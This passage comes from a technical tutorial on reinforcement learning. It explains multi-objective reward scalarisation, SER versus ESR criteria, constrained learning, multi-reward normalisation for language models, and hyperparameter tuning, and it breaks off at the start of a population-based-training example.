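Suppose the robot serves two customers, A and B, and an episode lasts one day. The robot's reward is now a vector $\mathbf{r}(s,a) = (r_1, \dots, r_m)$ with one component per objective, here the number of boxes delivered to A and the number delivered to B. The vector return $\mathbf{G}$ is the discounted sum of these vectors over an episode, and $\mathbf{v}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]$ is its average under policy $\pi$.

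One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes from policies that no other available policy dominates. On the front, the robot can only do better for A by doing worse for B, so somebody has to choose a point.

Linear scalarisation chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum:

$$g_{\text{lin}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^m w_i v_i^\pi$$

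Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, such as the best achievable value of each objective by itself. It weights each objective's distance from the ideal and chooses the policy whose largest weighted distance is smallest:

$$g_{\text{Ch}}(\pi) = \max_i\, w_i\, |v_i^\pi - z_i|$$

Suppose there are only three policies. The robot can serve A all day, serve B all day, or alternate between them, which wastes time on detours. Let $w$ be the weight on A and $1-w$ the weight on B, and let the ideal point be (10, 10).

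| Policy | Boxes to A and B | Weighted sum | Chebyshev distance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A | (10, 0) | $10w$ | 5 |
| Serve B | (0, 10) | $10(1-w)$ | 5 |
| Alternate | (4, 4) | 4 | **3** |

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so one of the first two policies always has a weighted sum of at least 5, while alternating always has 4. No weights make the robot alternate, even though neither of the other policies dominates alternating. The point (4, 4) lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) explains that weighted sums cannot find policies in such regions but Chebyshev scalarisation can.

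In practice, Chebyshev scalarisation is harder to use. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested both formulas with Q-learning and 11 sets of weights. The weighted sum was poor at finding solutions in the dents. Chebyshev scalarisation found several more but still missed part of the front, and both methods lost some good solutions found earlier in training. The ideal point is also often unknown, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026) estimates it during training. On fronts with deep dents, its most robust option was a smooth version of the Chebyshev formula, which approximates the maximum so that every objective has some influence on the gradient. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) adjusts the smoothness during training, staying close to the exact formula while the objectives agree and smoothing it when their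 gradients conflict.

### Every day, or on average?

The robot could instead toss a coin each morning to decide which customer to serve. Each customer would then get 5 boxes a day on average, more than either would get from alternating. The coin toss also has a smaller Chebyshev distance, 2.5 instead of 3. But each day, one customer would get nothing.

If the customers only care about their monthly totals, alternating is therefore a poor policy, and nothing is lost when the weighted sum excludes it. But the coin toss can't replace alternating when each customer needs some boxes every day, and in that case the weighted sum has missed a useful policy.

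Researchers express this difference with a utility function $u$, which turns a vector into a single number. The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average outcome, and the expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average utility of the individual outcomes:

$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

With minus the Chebyshev distance as the utility, the two criteria choose different policies:

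| Policy | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Serve A every day | −5 | −5 |
| Toss a coin each morning | **−2.5** | −5 |
| Alternate every day | −3 | **−3** |

In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy has a 50% higher average return than another on both objectives, but its utility is zero in every episode.

If $u$ is a weighted sum, SER and ESR are equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For other utilities, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, match SER to a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about average cost and delay, and ESR to a patient who undergoes a treatment once and cares about the utility of that outcome. They add a third criterion, which applies the utility at every step, for harms such as the force of a collision. Some problems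 need all three criteria. For example, a worker may be harmed by one large dose of a toxic substance, by a month's total or by years of low exposure. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods address only one of these timescales at a time.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that the usual value equation also fails under ESR with a non-linear utility. Suppose the day's utility is the smaller of the two box counts, and by noon A has received five boxes and B has received none. Five more boxes for A then add nothing, while five for B add 5. The value of the afternoon therefore depends on what happened in the morning, which an ordinary value function doesn't take into account. One remedy is to include the running totals in the state.

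Weighted sums have another weakness when policies can be random. All mixtures of serving A and serving B lie on a straight line. With equal weights they all score 5, and with any other weights the robot serves only one customer, so no weights single out a 7:3 split. Chebyshev scalarisation with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 does, giving an average of seven boxes for A and three for B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes this point in general and calls the advantage better controllability.

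### Changing the units

The effect of the weights also depends on the units of the rewards. Suppose the robot can take a short, steep aisle that saves time or a long, flat one that saves energy. The steep aisle is worth 2 for time and 0 for energy, and the flat one is worth 0 for time and 1 for energy. With equal weights, the robot takes the steep aisle. If an engineer records energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the flat aisle is worth 1,000 for energy and the robot switches to it, although nobody's priorities have changed.

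Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, avoid this problem by combining the objectives in policy space instead of adding their rewards. Their method trains a separate critic $Q_k$ for each objective. For each one it then computes the action probabilities that would serve this objective best without moving too far from the current policy:

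$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

The algorithm sets $\eta_k$ so that the average KL divergence between $q_k$ and the current policy reaches a limit $\epsilon_k$, which a person chooses. A larger limit gives objective $k$ more influence. It then fits one new policy to all the $q_k$ together.

Suppose the robot currently takes each aisle half the time. With $\epsilon_{\text{time}} = 0.19$, the time objective can shift the probabilities to 80% steep and 20% flat. With $\epsilon_{\text{energy}} = 0.08$, the energy objective can shift them to 30% steep and 70% flat. The best single fit to these two distributions is their average, 55% steep and 45% flat. Recording energy in watt-hours multiplies both $Q_{\text{energy}}$ and $\eta_{\text{energy}}$ by 1,000, so the result stays the same.

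Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that the method found every Pareto-optimal policy on a popular benchmark and outperformed scalarisation on difficult simulated and real robot tasks. The method is still a heuristic because a person has to pick the limits, but the limits don't depend on the objectives' units. Each critic's values also have to be calculated with the shared policy choosing the next action. If the energy critic's values were calculated as if the robot would always save energy from then on, they would be too high.

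### Weights that adjust themselves

An engineer may not know the right penalty for a near-collision but may know that near-collisions should happen on at most 1% of trips. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from such limits. It maximises the main return $J_R$ while keeping each cost $J_{C_k}$ below a threshold $d_k$, usually by means of the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

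The policy sees a weighted sum in which the multipliers $\lambda_k$ serve as the weights. Training also updates the multipliers with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_{C_k} - d_k)\big)$$

If the multiplier is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 10 and near-collisions happen on 3% of trips, which is 2 percentage points above the limit, the multiplier rises to 0.5 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.7. It keeps rising until the robot meets the limit, and it falls when the near-collision rate is below the limit.

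Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints of this kind as a more direct way to specify behaviour, though he concluded that no method of specifying rewards works everywhere. Thresholds can also be hard to choose. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that it is difficult to know in advance how much motor effort a robot will need.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared fixed weights with learned multipliers on a driving benchmark. They took a vision-language model that had learned to drive from examples and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The benchmark's overall score drops to zero in any scene where the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or breaks certain other rules.

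| Training | Stayed in drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on drivable area | 64.3% | 0.967 | 0.463 |
| Learned multipliers | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |

With both weighted sums, the car learned to make more progress and to leave the drivable area more often. Even a weight of 0.8 on staying inside the area hardly helped. The learned multipliers improved compliance, but compliance remained well below the 99% target.

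### How people choose weights

Studies suggest that people tuning a reward for the same task don't settle on the same weights. In a user study from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants adjusted the reward for a simulated lunar lander. Their final weights varied widely, especially those for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites earlier evidence that practitioners struggle even with Hungry-Thirsty, a small test world in which the reward is a weighted sum of a few variables. The paper proposes a score for how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with an expert's, which designers can use to check their weights.

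One difficulty is finding weights that work in many situations at once. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants used sliders to set weights for several grid worlds. Sometimes they looked for a single reward that worked in every world, and sometimes they designed a separate reward for each world and an algorithm inferred the common goal. Designing separate rewards took less time and led to policies with lower regret.

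However, different weights don't always lead to different behaviour. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated human arms on tasks such as pointing and tracking. When the reward had no effort penalty, changing the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. Too large an effort penalty made the arm fail its task. The best weight for a bonus also depends on how often the agent can collect it. In the tracking task, where the agent could earn the bonus many times per trial, smaller weights worked better.

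### Several rewards for one language model

Developers often want a language model's answers to be correct, short and in the right format. A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's total reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

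Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With several rewards, the usual practice has been to add them up before computing the advantage.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* how this loses information. In an example with two answers per prompt, each answer earns a reward of 0 or 1 for correctness and another of 0 or 1 for format. The two answers' totals are (0, 1) for one prompt and (0, 2) for another, where the better answer earned both rewards.

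| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.71 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1.41 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1.41, 1.41) |

GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases. With only two answers, normalised totals show which one is better but not by how much. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so an answer that scores higher on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that scores higher on one and ties on the other. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which preserves the difference. GRPO loses less information with larger groups, since totals of 0, 1 and 2 within one group still receive three different advantages.

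GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases, but a small model that Liu and colleagues trained this way to call software tools never produced the required format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format, and with GDPO 81% did. On AIME, a mathematics competition, another model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO roughly preserved this model's accuracy, and its main benefit was to cut the share of answers over 4,000 tokens from 91.5% to 6.5%.

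Adjusting the weights worked poorly in these experiments. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a larger model exceeded the limit, probably because short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

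Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, offer a partial explanation of how a goal with a positive weight can get worse. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on a weighted sum, the expected change in reward $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta \sum_j w_j\, \text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

where the covariances are taken over the model's own answers to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Suppose the variance of correctness is 0.2 and its covariance with brevity is −0.1. With weights of 0.5 each, the sum is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so correctness improves. With 0.3 on correctness and 0.7 on brevity, it is 0.06 − 0.07 = −0.01, and correctness gets worse.

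One study tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, including weighted sums, learned multipliers and smooth Chebyshev scalarisation. In most runs on one mathematics benchmark, accuracy fell from its peak while another objective improved, though this depended strongly on the model. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and became more faithful to the source but left out most of its content. Objectives interfered with each other in this way even when their gradients did not strongly conflict, so the dot-product test from the section on auxiliary tasks would miss some of the interference.

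Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. In one comparison it improved final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but it did not prevent the summaries from collapsing. The covariance formula also failed to predict some of the declines, because it describes only one small step.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes the normalisation again, because a reward with a large numerical range can dominate GRPO's standard deviation. It keeps the summed reward in the numerator but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which have no units. In the two-answer example, it gives advantages of ±0.5 for both (0, 1) and (0, 2), so it doesn't separate the cases that motivated GDPO. It still beat GDPO on average in coding tests, which suggests that failing to separate these cases is only part of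 the problem.

Girgis and colleagues normalise each reward and constraint separately before applying learned multipliers. Normalising the sum instead gives each constraint an effective weight equal to its multiplier times the constraint's standard deviation within the group, divided by the sum's standard deviation. A rule that 1% of answers break has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and a rule that half of them break has one of 0.5, so the same multiplier gives the second rule five times as much weight. In the driving test, separate normalisation raised the score from 0.743 to 0.774. In harder synthetic scenes where the car had to correct its course, the score rose from 0.436 to 0.516, compared with 0.444 before reinforcement learning.

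Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, return to combining policies. Their method, PRISM, trains one model to act as a separate policy for each reward, plus one that represents failures of any kind. When the model generates text, PRISM adds the reward policies' scores for the next token and subtracts the failure policy's scores. A user can change the weights in this sum during generation without retraining the model.

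The table shows selected results from these studies. Each row uses its own measure, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and task | Summed rewards, GRPO | GDPO | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, coding, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, coding, 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |
| Liang and colleagues, science questions, 1.5 billion | 63.2 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
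| Liang and colleagues, science questions, 3 billion | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Girgis and colleagues, school mathematics, 7 billion | – | 76.8 | 88.7 |

In the first four rows, GDPO's results are close to plain GRPO's, and each new method performs best in the study that introduced it. Liang and colleagues may not have tested GDPO as its inventors intended, because their formula rescales the summed advantages within each group instead of across the batch. With two answers, this rescaling would make (0, 1) and (0, 2) identical again. Much of PRISM's gain in the 1.5-billion-parameter row came from better formatting.

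Separate normalisation can also give minor goals too much influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of annotated training logs, describes four variants of GDPO that all failed to beat a single gated reward. According to the logs, the normalisation caused the correctness signal to be overwhelmed. The evidence is limited, since one run ran out of memory and another was unstable. But the recommendation to give the minor rewards only when the model's answer is correct agrees with what Liu and colleagues found.

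### Is a single number enough?

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), disputing in particular the claims that a single scalar reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including trade-offs and attitudes to risk, and that general methods for maximising it are preferable to specialised multi-objective ones.

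The claim about goals holds for some versions of the two-customer problem. If each day must be balanced, the designer can give the robot one reward every evening, equal to the utility of that day's deliveries. This reward is a single number, and maximising its average is exactly the ESR criterion. The state has to include the running totals.

It fails for SER with a non-linear utility. Under any scalar reward, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the returns from serving A and serving B, so it cannot exceed both. Equal weights make all three policies tie, so the robot may choose the coin toss but has no reason to prefer it. The same happens with a constraint such as "deliver as much as possible to A, provided that B gets five boxes a day on average". With the right multiplier, the policy that satisfies the constraint ties with policies that violate it.

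*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a proof by Miura that vector rewards can express strictly more goals than scalar rewards when the reward can depend only on the current situation. It also cites a proof that some multi-objective problems have no equivalent scalar objective, and treats constraints and attitudes to risk as further challenges.

The claim about generality is harder to settle. Formally, the multi-objective problem is more general, because a scalar is a vector with one component. But even an agent with vector rewards can take only one action at a time, so it has to weigh its objectives before it acts. The practical question is therefore when to combine them. Garau-Luis and colleagues note that weighted rewards are hard to tune if priorities change over time. If the price of electricity doubles, a robot that learned only a combined value cannot separate out the part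 due to energy. A robot with a separate critic for each objective can reweight its estimates immediately, but those estimates still describe its old behaviour, and finding the best new behaviour takes more training. Another option is to prepare for such changes by keeping a separate policy for each preference.

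## Hyperparameters: settings chosen by hand or by rule

Besides reward weights, a learning algorithm needs many other settings that it does not learn, called hyperparameters. One is the discount factor $\gamma$. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's parameters, and the network size limits how complicated a policy can be. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions, which encourages exploration. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 3 hyperparameters for basic Q-learning, 16 for DQN (an early version of Q-learning with deep networks) and 34 for Agent57 (2020).

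Garau-Luis and colleagues also count tuning as a heuristic. Different settings produce different policies, and whoever tunes decides which policy to keep. Suppose the same training algorithm, run with three sets of hyperparameters, produces the fast, steady and cautious warehouse policies from the first section. An engineer who scores them on a dry floor keeps the fast one, while an engineer who scores each policy on the floor where it does worst keeps the cautious one.

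The discount factor can directly change behaviour. Suppose the robot can deliver either a small box, for a reward of 4 after 5 steps, or a large order, for a reward of 10 after 50 steps.

| $\gamma$ | Small box | Large order | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 × 0.99⁵ = 3.80 | 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05 | Large order |
| 0.95 | 3.10 | 0.77 | Small box |
| 0.90 | 2.36 | 0.05 | Small box |

The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.98. A low discount factor also gives little weight to distant dangers. A penalty of 3 for a flat battery 50 steps away counts as 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.23 at 0.95.

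### 82,620 experiments on cooperating agents

The 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which defined robustness and resilience separately, tested how hyperparameters affect both. It covers 18 tasks in four simulated environments: pairs of robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. The researchers started from one default configuration and varied 15 hyperparameters one at a time, using three multi-agent algorithms, including MAPPO and MADDPG.

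They trained the policies without disturbances and then tested them under 13 kinds of uncertainty. Six affect observations: random noise, an attack that searches for the worst error at each step, and a learned attack, each applied either weakly to all agents or strongly to one. Six similar ones affect actions, and the last changes the environment, for example an object's mass. Each policy was evaluated 27 times, with one undisturbed test, 13 tests of robustness and 13 of resilience. Across 5 random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 configurations, this gives 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620 evaluations, but far fewer training runs.

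In one example, tuning for cooperation (the team's undisturbed return) significantly reduced robustness and resilience. But policies with better cooperation usually withstood mild disturbances better too. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Tuning in a simulator without disturbances is therefore a reasonable start when only mild disturbances are expected, but it is a poor guide to how policies will handle severe failures.

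Two of the settings need a definition. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) calculates how much better an action turned out than the critic expected:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one reward and otherwise relies on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses all the rewards that followed, which makes it noisier. PopArt rescales the critic's targets during training to keep their size manageable. The table gives the average effects of single changes and the researchers' explanations.

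| Setting | Effect | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing (one network for all agents) | Harmful | Agents with different jobs need different policies |
| GAE | Harmful | Irregular rewards make the critic's errors worse |
| PopArt | Harmful | Rescaling may be unnecessary when reward sizes are stable |
| Early stopping (keeping the best saved policy instead of the last) | Helpful | Robustness keeps changing after cooperation levels off |
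| Higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor | Helpful | The critic can keep up with the changing policy |
| Leaky ReLU (passes a weak signal where a standard ReLU unit outputs zero) | Helpful | Inactive ReLU units may switch on unexpectedly under a shift |

These averages depend on the tasks. In additional tests without disturbances, Li and colleagues used a simulated runner whose six joints act as separate agents. Switching GAE off cut the runner's return from 19,273 to 6,629, while switching parameter sharing off raised it from 19,273 to 28,280. In a small StarCraft battle, switching GAE off made almost no difference, but switching parameter sharing off cut the score from 18.6 to 11.6.

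The early-stopping result should also be read with caution, because the rule saves the policy with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience, the same measures the study reports. The saved policy therefore cannot score lower on that sum than the last one. On average, the rule raised robustness by 13.62% and the other two measures by less than 3%. An engineer can apply it only by simulating the relevant disturbances during training, so stopping when the undisturbed return peaks does not implement the same rule.

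Li and colleagues then picked the best combination of settings for each task, which improved cooperation by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% on average. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each combination by its combined score on these measures. However, the same combinations also improved the robustness of ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness, by 65.83%, so the gains are unlikely to be due only to lucky selection.

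The individual recommendations also did not simply add up to the best combinations. In a regression on the combined results, Leaky ReLU and switching GAE off received slightly negative weights, although both had helped on their own. Parameter sharing received a positive weight, which the researchers attribute to the traffic tasks, where all agents do the same job. Lower discount factors helped in the robot-hand and voltage tasks, which last about 80 and 200 steps, while higher ones helped in tasks of 1,000 steps or more.

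Robustness did not carry over reliably between kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues found significantly lower correlations between observation, action and environment uncertainties than within each group, though calling the groups "uncorrelated", as they do, overstates this result. They found a similar difference between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all. An engineer who tunes a warehouse fleet to handle slipping wheels therefore still has to test it with dirty camera lenses, both on one robot and on the whole fleet.

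### Settings that work on one task only

Tuning for each task separately would matter little if one configuration worked everywhere. Adkins and colleagues measure how far an algorithm is from this ideal. They rescale the scores in each environment $e$ to make them comparable, write $\Gamma(e,h)$ for the score with hyperparameters $h$, and define sensitivity as

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)$$

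The first term allows different settings for each environment, and the second requires the same settings for all of them. Suppose setting A scores 0.9 in one warehouse and 0.3 in another, B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and C scores 0.7 and 0.6. Tuning separately for each warehouse gives an average of 0.85. The best single choice is C, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.20.

They applied this to variants of PPO on five simulated robots, in more than 4.3 million training runs. Some of these variants rescale observations, advantages or value targets, which many researchers expected to make tuning easier. None of them clearly both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling advantages improved the tuned score, but two increased sensitivity more than performance. Part of an algorithm's apparent improvement may therefore come from a greater reliance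 on tuning.

Testing on only a few tasks can make an algorithm seem less sensitive to its hyperparameters than it is. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DQN appears insensitive to its settings on three classic control problems until a lunar-landing task is added. Testing too few values of a hyperparameter can also mislead. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a sharp rise or fall on a sensitivity plot may only reflect gaps between the tested values.

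The settings that matter most also change from task to task. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that PPO's performance depended mainly on the learning rate in one task, on the limit to each policy update in another, and on GAE's $\lambda$ in a third.

Good hyperparameter settings partly transfer to new environments. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained policies from fixed logs on 114 datasets. They then pooled the best tenth of trials from each known environment and set each numerical hyperparameter's default to its median in that pool. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that produced the data, these defaults scored 0.70 in 25 environments not used to choose them. A standard library's defaults scored 0.47 and full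 tuning scored 0.93, so the pooled defaults achieved half of full tuning's gain over the library defaults without any trials on the new task.

When an algorithm isn't very sensitive to its hyperparameters, an engineer can train a robot for a second warehouse without repeating the search for good settings. UNREAL tolerates different settings in this way, but that tolerance doesn't mean a trained robot can handle a wet floor.

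### Tuning to the random seeds

A random seed determines the chance events in a training run, such as the network's initial parameters. Suppose ten settings are equally good, each with an average return of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 across seeds. If an engineer tries each setting once, the best result will be about 65 on average. New runs with the setting that produced it will still average 50.

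Eimer and colleagues measured this effect by tuning PPO on some seeds and testing the chosen settings on others. The task was Acrobot, in which the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum and lower scores are better. They compared random search with DEHB, which tries many settings in short runs, gives longer runs to the promising ones and derives new candidates from them.

| Seeds per setting | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, test seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, test seeds |
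|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB found better settings on the tuning seeds when it used one or three of them, but the results were more than four times worse on the test seeds. Using more tuning seeds helped random search but did not fix this problem for DEHB. On another task, Pendulum, DEHB's gap with one seed was much smaller (112 against 151). Still, a paper that reports its own method on tuning seeds and rival methods on new ones can show a large false advantage.

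Another remedy is to search for settings that give consistent results. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, choose hyperparameters $x$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi)] - \alpha\,\text{Var}[J(\pi)]$$

where the mean and variance are taken over repeated training runs. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a setting with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 30 scores 80 − 18 = 62, while one with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 69.5 and wins. Their method builds on Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next trial. It repeats each trial between 2 and 20 times and stops early if even an optimistic estimate falls below a pessimistic estimate for the best setting so far.

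Across 19 pairs of algorithm and environment, this method had an average rank of 1.79 among four methods, compared with 3.42 for Bayesian optimisation that considers only the mean. Its lead over a version that always repeats a trial twice was not statistically significant. The user still has to choose $\alpha$, and its effect depends on the reward's units. Multiplying all returns by 10 multiplies their mean by 10 and their variance by 100. The variance also measures only differences between training runs, so a setting with low variance can still produce robots that all fail on a wet floor.

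### Hand tuning, search and schedules

Practitioners traditionally try values by hand or on a grid. A grid with three values for each of seven hyperparameters needs 3⁷ = 2,187 runs. Random search draws combinations from chosen ranges and can stop after any number of runs.

Eimer and colleagues gave automatic tuners budgets of 16 and 64 full training runs on three simulated robots from Brax and three Procgen games, then compared the results with published hand-tuned settings. They also ranked population-based tuners. These are the average ranks on test seeds, where lower is better.

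| Method | Robots, 16 runs | Robots, 64 runs | Games, 16 runs | Games, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hand-tuned settings | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Random search | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| DEHB | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The hand-tuned settings for the games came from 810 runs, more than 12 times the larger budget, and nobody had reported the budget for the robots. DEHB therefore beat hand tuning on the games with far less computation, while random search did worse than hand tuning. At an equal budget, hand tuning would presumably have looked weaker. With only six tasks and three tuning attempts on each, the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

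Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, compared Bayesian optimisation, which that test left out, with random search and a method that stops weak runs early, on two simple balancing tasks. They preferred a version of Bayesian optimisation that allows for noise, and found that stopping runs early could hurt. DEHB also relies on short runs but did well on the harder tasks, so early results can be informative in some tasks and misleading in others.

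Learned schedules change a setting during training, for example by reducing exploration over time. Meta-gradient methods calculate how a small change in a hyperparameter would affect learning and adjust the hyperparameter accordingly. Eimer and colleagues note that this requires extra computation and access to the algorithm's gradients, and they did not include it in their comparison. Population-based training also produces schedules, but one such method changed its settings at most once in most of Eimer and colleagues' runs.

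A fair test of schedules must separate the benefit of changing a setting during training from the benefit of a better search. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) therefore lets competing tuners also search over a learning-rate schedule, within the same budget. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) compares against random search with fixed settings. If random search performs better, the schedule has probably favoured quick gains over the final result.

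Unequal tuning can also change which learning algorithm seems best. Omi and colleagues found that one algorithm overtook another after both had been tuned. Results varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, although the two kinds of variation were similar among the best quarter of settings. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method, including the baseline, the same tuning budget and search space, and testing it on new seeds. For a claim about robustness, the baseline should also be tuned against the same disturbances as the proposed method. Otherwise the proposed method may win only because its designers tuned it for the test.

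### Is automated tuning still a heuristic?

Whether automated tuning counts as a heuristic depends on the method. Meta-gradients arguably do not, because they fit almost exactly into meta-learning, a separate type in the 2021 review. The case for excluding random search is weaker, since it learns nothing and follows a procedure that a person wrote. Bayesian optimisation falls in between, because it learns a model of the scores but searches within limits that a person set.

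Adkins and colleagues point out that automatic tuners have their own "hyper-hyperparameters", such as the number of repeats or the weight on variance. They suggest measuring whether performance is any less sensitive to these than to the settings they replace.

Recent systems automate more of the tuning. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that revises the training recipe of a small language model during training. The team reached 41.58% accuracy, compared with 32.11% for a single general-purpose agent with the same budget of training steps. It also looked for faults in the reward checks and reference answers, which ordinary tuning would leave alone. The team still needs a measure of success, and if that measure is accuracy under undisturbed conditions, automation will only speed up the search for settings that do well in those conditions and may not be robust.

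## Populations of agents

The tuners in the previous section run many training jobs and keep one result. Population-based methods also train many agents, but they use more than one of them. Garau-Luis and colleagues define these methods by their search for the best of several agents, but neither of their examples quite fits that definition. In one, the agents have different objectives, and the engineer wants to keep many of them because each suits a different priority. In the other, which addresses partial observability, game-playing agents were trained against one another, so the population supplied opponents and teammates.

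A population can therefore be a set of candidates, a collection of solutions to keep, or a group of opponents and partners to train with. These uses affect robustness differently. A search among candidates produces one policy, whose robustness depends on how well the selection score measures it. A collection may contain a replacement that works if the environment changes. Opponents and partners shape a policy during training but are not deployed with it.

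### Copy the better agent, then change its settings

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) tuned hyperparameters during a single round of training. Each agent learns by gradient descent with its own hyperparameters. Every 1 to 10 million steps, it compares its recent returns with the other agents' returns. In one version, an agent in the bottom 20% copies the network and hyperparameters of a random agent in the top 20%. It then multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training.

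Suppose that four warehouse robots train in simulation with different learning rates, and that at each check the worst copies the best.

| Robot | Learning rate | Return at first check | Action | New learning rate | Return at second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
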